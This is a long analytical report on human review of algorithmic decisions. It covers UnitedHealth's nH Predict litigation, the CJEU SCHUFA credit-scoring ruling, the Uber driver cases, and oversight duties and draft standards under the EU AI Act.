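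NaviHealth told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. But STAT found the target in a case manager's 2023 performance goals and in a presentation that tracked results month by month.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Two other former case managers, who spoke anonymously, also said that missing the target could lead to discipline. The documents support what they said about the target itself, though former employees may have grievances.

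This differs from automation bias because the case managers, by their own account, often noticed that a prediction was wrong. Better training or a clearer display therefore wouldn't have helped them much. The target also hides the algorithm's mistakes. If staff get patients out by the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate in the records.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT it was false to claim that it used the tool to deny care or rewarded employees for doing so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

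Insurers also have reasonable grounds to monitor how long patients stay. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare was paying, and most patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. Several former employees said the algorithm helped them understand patients' needs, and objected only to how managers used it.

But if the estimate is only a guide for patients and families, it is hard to see why a case manager's performance should depend on matching it. Even if a physician made every denial, as UnitedHealth says, the company could still have influenced the recommendations those physicians received. A medical director who sees a recommendation to stop paying can't tell whether the case manager thought the patient was ready to leave care or was worried about missing the target.

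### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and estates later joined the case. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and dismissed those who deviated from the predictions.

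The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim held that the federal Medicare Act overrode most of them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeal process before suing, because it would have been futile.

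The contract claim depends on UnitedHealth's documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs argue that they paid premiums for that review and got an algorithm instead. If the court asks only whether a physician made each decision, UnitedHealth may have a good defence. The plaintiffs may find it easier to argue under the duty of good faith that the reviewers' targets made the promised review worthless.

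UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" medical directors for the named plaintiffs, which would have largely excluded the targets. The court refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, but not the algorithm's source code. These records could show how disagreeing with nH Predict affected employees.

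In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth denied the paragraph about the 1% target without saying which part it disputes. The court had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

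### Why the "90% error rate" proves little

Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". The plaintiffs infer this from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but people who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose claims were denied.

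Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal, and 45 of them win. The reversal rate is 90% of appealed denials, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.5%, if the other 950 were correct, to 99.5%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But many patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or can't wait for a decision.

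A reversal means that a reviewer disagreed with the decision to stop paying, but that decision may have had causes other than the algorithm's estimate, so reversals don't measure the algorithm's accuracy either. Appeals also don't reveal estimates that were too long, because nobody appeals when an insurer pays for too many days.

Winning an appeal didn't always settle the matter either. Gloria Bent won two in July 2022 over her husband's care after brain surgery, but she lost her appeal against a third denial, which came within days. The day after he came home, he had to go back to hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so the company could restart its review. NaviHealth said repeated denials can have good reasons, such as a newly installed wheelchair ramp.

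The reported rise in denials is also disputed. The District Court cites a 2024 Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence of a change, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

### Whether the new rules reach the targets

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, not on software that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but can't end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A judge applied the same principle in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), ruling that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual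 assessment of their need for physical therapy.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software must not rely solely on group data or replace the provider's judgment. The Medicare Act would probably override this law for Medicare Advantage patients, as it overrode most of the claims in *Lokken*, but the law can still protect Californians with other private insurance.

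| Practice | Federal rule | SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Software denies care by itself | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A physician denies care only because the predicted date has arrived | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A physician gives individual reasons, using a file from a case manager with a 1% target | Not prohibited by itself | Not prohibited by itself |
| A case manager has 40 patients | No limit | No limit |

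Both laws would have helped Walter if they had applied to her, because her physician would have had to consider her actual condition. Neither law directly addresses the targets. A regulator could use a target as evidence that individual assessments were a formality, but would first have to find out about it. STAT relied on confidential documents, and the plaintiffs in *Lokken* needed a court order.

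Requiring a physician's decision can work against patients. Until November 2023, naviHealth did not let its front-line staff approve rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases needed a physician because they were complex. It also told STAT that it didn't know its denial rates.

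### What a standard would have to control

A standard for joint decisions should therefore cover reviewers' working conditions as well as their authority. Most importantly, an employer shouldn't score individual reviewers on how often they agree with the AI. It could instead have independent clinicians reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the prediction. The sample should include approvals as well as denials, so that reviewers have no reason to approve everything. Random sampling would also avoid the selection problem in appeals.

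The standard should limit caseloads according to how long a proper review takes. It should also require the employer to record how much extra work it takes to disagree with the AI, how often the final decision-maker accepts the reviewer's view, and whether reviewers who often disagree with it face retraining or dismissal. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected fewer errors when doing so took more effort, and a threat to someone's job is a much stronger deterrent than extra effort.

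The employer could measure the effect of a target with a seeded-error test, giving reviewers files with predictions known to be wrong, once with the target in force and once with it suspended. If reviewers corrected many more errors with the target suspended, the employer would know that the problem was the target rather than their ability to notice mistakes.

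## Credit scoring: when the law treats the score as the decision

UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict is that a physician made every denial. The German credit agency SCHUFA similarly argued that its credit scores were only information and that its clients decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, even if a person at the bank signs off on the loan decision.

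### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

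Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. A court can respond by asking whether the employee contributed anything, as a Dutch court did in a case about Uber drivers, or by looking for an earlier decision that no human took part in, as the CJEU did.

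### The applicant, the agency and the bank

SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, much as nH Predict compares patients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

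SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, partly because under the GDPR's preamble a decision may include a "measure". The second condition was easily met because the question before the Court concerned a score that SCHUFA produced automatically.

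The third condition depended on how banks used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that if a bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant, so producing it is already an automated decision.

The Court did not ask what the bank's employee did. SCHUFA's computers had produced the score before the employee began reviewing the file, so under the judgment, even an hour's review could not change the fact that the scoring was automated. The Court did not hold that a bank's review is worthless.

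The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have had it. Companies could also have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act authorised SCHUFA's scoring, so it did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because that paragraph regulates the use of scores, not their production.

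### What the scorer now has to do

The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The agency must qualify for one of the three exceptions, provide the safeguards that go with it, and explain the score to the person it describes. The lender keeps its own duties if its refusal is also fully automated.

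This shifts responsibility to the agency, the opposite of a moral crumple zone. It also fits what the agency controls, since only the agency can correct a wrong entry in its database or remove a badly chosen factor from its formula. But the agency can't grant the loan. If OQ persuaded someone at SCHUFA that an entry was wrong, SCHUFA could recalculate her score. Article 22 would not oblige the bank to reopen her application, though, so she might need a person to review her case at each company.

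The same reasoning could apply to much more than credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions. A company that sells employers a ranking of job applicants could be making automated decisions about those applicants if employers interview only the people at the top.

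### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold for how heavily a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It refers both to a bank that "draws strongly" on the score and to a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds stricter. *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* (2023), which the law firm Noerr published on the day of the ruling, is stricter still and describes the problem as scores that companies use as the "sole basis" for their decisions. If a bank also looks at income and savings and refuses 70% of applicants with low scores, whether the score counts as the decision might depend on which phrase a judge prefers.

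The usual defence of such wording is that a number would be easy to exploit. If the limit were 95%, a bank at 96% could get under it by approving a few more low scorers and change nothing for the rest. Courts also routinely apply words like "significant". Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. Later cases may make the test more precise, but until they do, agencies have to guess whether a prohibition applies to them.

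A more serious objection is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the bank uses it. An agency could sell the same score to two banks, one that refuses everyone below a cut-off and another that treats the score as a minor factor. The agency's calculation would be an automated decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's, and the agency might not know which bank used the cut-off.

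An agency could ask its clients to promise not to rely too heavily on the score, but such a promise is easy to make and hard to verify, so it would do little to protect applicants. It would be better to ask each bank what share of low scorers it approves, since a bank can count them. The safest course is for the agency to assume that Article 22 covers every score it sells. It would then explain some scores that it didn't legally have to explain, which seems a small burden, but it would also need an exception under Article 22 for every score.

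### Explaining the score, and attempts to change the law

Fourteen months later, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, which shows why she might want an explanation.

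In this case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It must cover the procedure and principles applied to her data, but not necessarily disclose the algorithm. A formula would be useless to most people, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court can examine the material in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains.

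An explanation like this could also help the bank's reviewer, who can do little with the score alone. For example, a loan officer who knows that a missed payment in 2021 lowered the score can ask the applicant about it.

In 2024, the German government responded to the SCHUFA judgment by proposing to replace Paragraph 31 with a new Paragraph 37a. The new paragraph would have expressly authorised producing credit scores as well as using them, and banned scoring based on data such as addresses, social media use and payments into and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early in 2025.

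The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The Commission's text would have let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would have helped scorers as well as banks, because both need an exception under the SCHUFA judgment.

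Member states seem less keen on changing Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have removed the proposed changes. That text was only a draft, and amendments take effect only if both the Council and the European Parliament adopt them.

### The Uber drivers and the "purely symbolic" review

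The court in SCHUFA avoided deciding whether a reviewer did any real work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide this in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud.

Uber said its software only detected possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The first court to hear the case accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

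The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers, holding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the team worked remotely in Kraków and that Uber had not established its members' qualifications or knowledge. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found that this made human involvement plausible enough (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*).

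The court wanted evidence about each driver's case, and a written procedure requiring two people to agree wasn't enough. An interview is imperfect evidence of careful review, because one employee can listen to a driver and then do what the software recommends, while another might study a driver's trips for an hour without phoning anyone. But in an interview the driver can supply facts that the software doesn't have, which gives the reviewer a chance to form an independent view. Uber maintained that its review was meaningful and pointed out that the rulings concerned a few drivers between 2018 and 2020.

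In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered. ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had supplied only more details of the human review and nothing about the automated part.

In linked rulings, the appeal court also treated other processes at Uber and the ride-hailing firm Ola as automated decisions. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists ride assignment, price calculation and Ola's "fraud probability scores" among them.

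Regulators can apply Article 22 without waiting for a driver to sue. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud and suspending or permanently removing them over low ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions*, 2026). The authority found no human intervention in these decisions, so it didn't have to judge the quality of a review. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

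### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes credit scoring. A minister can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

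This puts the Amsterdam question into legislation, but failing the test has less serious consequences than in the EU. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A British bank with a token reviewer may therefore be able to keep its process if it adds the required safeguards.

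The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Earlier guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, still gives a good idea of what to look for. Under that guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside the other evidence and factors the system didn't consider.

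British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after Britain had left the EU. It is therefore less certain in Britain than in the EU that an agency makes a decision when it produces a score.

### A bank that follows the score in 98% of cases

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, and the score favours refusing 2,000 and approving 8,000. Loan officers make the final decisions and depart from the score 200 times, so they follow it in 98% of cases. The effect on applicants depends on which 200 decisions departed from the score.

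| Where the officers departed from the score | Low scorers refused | High scorers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Only to approve low scorers | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 0 of 8,000 |
| Equally often in both groups | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |
| Only to refuse high scorers | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) |

The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score, and the share of low scorers it refuses is the best starting point for judging that. The second and third rows look like refusal in "almost all cases". The first row is arguable, although the overall agreement rate is the same. In the third row, the officers exercise judgment 200 times but never help anyone with a low score.

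The bank could reply that its officers would have refused the same people anyway. It could test this by having other officers decide a random sample of old applications without seeing the scores. If they refused 95% of the low scorers, the score would have made little difference. If they refused 60%, the score would probably have decided many of the other 40%. A court might still reject this defence, because the CJEU relied on a finding about what happens to people with low scores, not about what would have happened to them without the scores.

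Under the Amsterdam test, the bank would have to show what an officer did for the applicant who complained, which it can't do with the 98% figure. The bank could support its case with a file containing a note of a phone call and a payslip that the agency never saw, and with proof that the officer was trained to assess credit. A log showing that the officer opened the file for 15 seconds would weaken that case. The bank could therefore win against one applicant and lose against another with the same score.

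Much of the same evidence would matter under the British test, but so would how much of the decision came from profiling and whether the officers were free to disagree. If they had to justify their decision in writing only when they departed from the score, or had targets for agreeing with it, as naviHealth's case managers did, the 98% figure would look much worse.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses a checklist from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, notes that very few overrides may mean either that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. The checklist recommends tracking error-detection rates as well as overrides. A bank could measure error detection with a seeded-error test, giving officers 100 files of creditworthy applicants with falsely low scores. The officers' usual agreement with the score would be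 reassuring if they approved 80 of these applicants, but not if they approved five.

None of the legal tests requires a bank to measure how often its officers catch wrong scores. An officer who phoned every applicant might satisfy the Amsterdam court and still miss most of the errors.

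## The EU AI Act's Article 14 and the standards being written for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively". In this respect it goes further than the legal tests for credit scoring, because it isn't enough that a person takes part. The article applies to hiring, lending, policing and many other fields, which makes it the most developed attempt to set one rule on human oversight for every sector. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which European committees are still writing.

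### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. These purposes include hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports the European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

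A provider can decide for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. One permitted ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could still lead the reviewer to follow such a system, which Article 14 would not cover. They suggest requiring providers to consider automation bias before using this exception.

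The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, labels passages that the Omnibus changed, and there is no such label on Article 14.

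### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Inattention is easy to foresee, so a provider probably can't design only for an attentive reviewer.

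Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must choose them before the system goes on the market, when it may know little about the hospital or office that will use the system.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

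- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

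These points concern what reviewers are able to do, not how often they succeed. NaviHealth's case managers could always recommend more days of care, so they had something like the power in point (d), but they could lose their jobs for using it too often. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 makes results matter, because oversight isn't effective if a warning leaves reviewers as biased as before. Their reading is sensible, but courts may not accept it.

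Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and the AI Act names only the one in point (b). It leaves out the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which the cardiologists made when they misdiagnosed severe aortic stenosis even though the AI was correct. A cautious provider might therefore design its system to make reviewers doubt every output. The consequences of wrong overrides would then fall on the deployer and the people affected. One could defend the Act's emphasis as accepting some human errors to keep decisions with people, but nothing in the legislative history confirms that lawmakers intended this.

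Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception applies where people may most need the protection.

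Even where the rule applies, two reviewers who work separately both start from the machine's match. If the software wrongly matches two people who look alike, both reviewers may accept the match because of the same resemblance. The check would be stronger if each reviewer saw several similar faces without knowing which one the software chose.

### What the deployer must do

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the main duties that Article 26 places on deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures assigned to it, ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, although a missed cancer can take longer than that to appear.

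Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". It sets no maximum caseload, though a lawyer could argue that a reviewer with ten seconds per case lacks support. It also doesn't prohibit targets for agreeing with the AI, so naviHealth's 1% target would not obviously have broken it.

### How a standard becomes "harmonised"

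The European Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) listed human oversight among the subjects to cover while the AI Act was still a proposal. A joint committee, JTC 21, then writes a draft. National standards bodies invite comments on it, the committee revises it, and the national members vote.

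If they approve it, every CEN member has to adopt it as a national standard without changes, as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) explains. An annex, known as Annex ZA, links the standard to the legal requirements it is meant to cover. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), a companion draft on quality management, has one too. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Citation makes it a harmonised standard, and if a provider follows it, the provider's system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the cited standard on oversight, a regulator that thinks recruiters can't oversee the software has to show why the standard wasn't enough. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method meets the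 requirements.

A weak standard would therefore fail to help reviewers and would also protect the providers that followed it. The presumption covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A hospital can't prove that it supported its doctors by showing that its software follows a harmonised standard.

### The draft standard on human oversight

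The provisions on human oversight have moved from Part 1 to Part 3 of EN 18229 during 2026. In February, VDE still described a single planned standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In March, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (ISS, 2026) listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By May, CEN was circulating a draft of Part 1 that covered only logging. The current draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight.

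DIN, the German standards body, published this draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It remains a draft, so following it doesn't yet create a presumption. The draft isn't specific to any sector, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the AI Act mostly calls providers.

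The contents that DIN lists divide oversight measures into three groups, which the cases in other sectors help to explain:

| Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An official re-examines a sample of refused benefit claims |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A user-in-charge takes the wheel after a transition demand |
| Continuous monitoring | A driver watches the road while the car steers |

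The draft also has clauses on overload, how quickly a person must react, and what to do if no person could react in time. Another clause covers limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures. It could matter a great deal for responsibility, because a provider that can leave any remaining risk to "human review" has little reason to fix it.

For biometric identification, the draft covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and to keep the reviewers independent. Such a block would make the reviewers a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the deployer could not use a match until the reviewers had approved it.

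The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it. The testing clause goes further than the wording of Article 14, but the two clauses together fill less than one of the draft's roughly 30 pages, which leaves little room for a detailed method. The final version will do little for reviewers if a provider can satisfy it by testing a few of its own staff, who know the system well and have plenty of time.

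A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft with a German comment period until 16 February 2026. The standard offers guidance, and following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, but a court could treat it as evidence of what careful organisations do.

### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

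Companies that can't wait for the standards can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The agency developed it with participants in a national pilot scheme. Its two invented examples are an insulin pump that proposes doses for a doctor to approve and a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

The guide's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it to test and train reviewers before the system goes live. For example, the pump might propose an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. This seeded-error test divides the work sensibly, because the provider knows how the system fails and the deployer has the reviewers.

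AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This is clearly right for insulin but may be too strict for family aid, where the office could put an invented family's file through the normal queue and delete it before paying anyone. Officials who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so the test will probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. The guide also sets no pass mark.

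Under the guide, a system should also record what it proposed and what the person finally did. Without this record, nobody can calculate how often reviewers override the AI. AESIA wants training to include an assessment, with special attention to new versions of the system. It also wants a plan for continuing the work after someone stops the system, since a patient, for example, may still need insulin.

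Some of the guide's other advice is weaker. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person approve each action, even if there are many. But it sets no limit on how many actions one person should approve, and a doctor with 500 doses to check each day may end up just clicking through them. The guide is also inconsistent about who has final responsibility. Its introduction places it on the responsible people at both the provider and the deployer, but its discussion of automation bias places it on the people who interact with the system. The second version could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

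### Providers have the duty, but deployers control many of the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on automation bias on the provider, who is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the research they review also traces the bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the social environment. The deployer controls or influences most of these.

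The provider of the family-aid system might display a clear warning about automation bias on every screen. That may be everything point (b) seems to demand, but if the office gives each official 200 files a day and praises whoever finishes first, the officials will probably approve whatever the system proposes. If the provider instead designed a poor interface, the office could do little except buy another system.

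Laux and Ruschemeier think existing law can fill part of this gap. They argue that Article 26, which requires reviewers to have the "necessary" training and support, should be read together with Article 14 to decide what is necessary. Deployers would then have to address the causes of bias that they control. This interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a deployer could reasonably dispute it. An explicit rule on workload would be easier to enforce.

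Laux and Ruschemeier also want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duties change as the evidence does. Such clauses are common in technical regulation. But the research often doesn't show clearly what a provider should do. A provider that looked up cognitive forcing would find one experiment in which it reduced over-reliance and another, on heart sounds, in which it didn't help. Larger companies can hire psychologists to interpret these results, but small ones may need more definite guidance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a checklist that experts verify and keep up to date, as a cheaper alternative to testing every arrangement.

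### Proving bias when nobody knows the right answer

To punish a breach of point (b), a regulator would have to show that the provider hadn't enabled reviewers to remain aware of the bias. The best evidence might be that the bias occurred, but a single mistake can't establish this, because an official who approves one wrong payment may have been biased, careless or unlucky. Psychologists usually need many decisions, and often an experiment, to tell the difference. Repeating the work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records. Time stamps, for example, could show that an official spent four seconds on each file.

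In some fields, people can't agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider states that its software should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. The employer's reviewer may still consider the result fair. The measure is unstable with so few applicants, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law doesn't use a fixed 80% rule. If the reviewer accepts the list, no one can say with confidence whether that was automation bias or a reasonable judgment.

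Testing can avoid part of this problem. An employer could give a reviewer two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, with a much lower score for the woman. The two scores should match, whatever the correct score is, so a reviewer who accepts both has missed an error. The test finds only this kind of unfairness, and only if the reviewer sees both files.

### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could test whether oversight works. In the first, the auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that someone has told the reviewers about automation bias, that they have had training, and that there is a stop button. This approach is inexpensive and familiar, but a company can tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors.

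In the second approach, researchers watch reviewers oversee the system for a set period and record how many problems they detect and whether they override the right outputs. This measures what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

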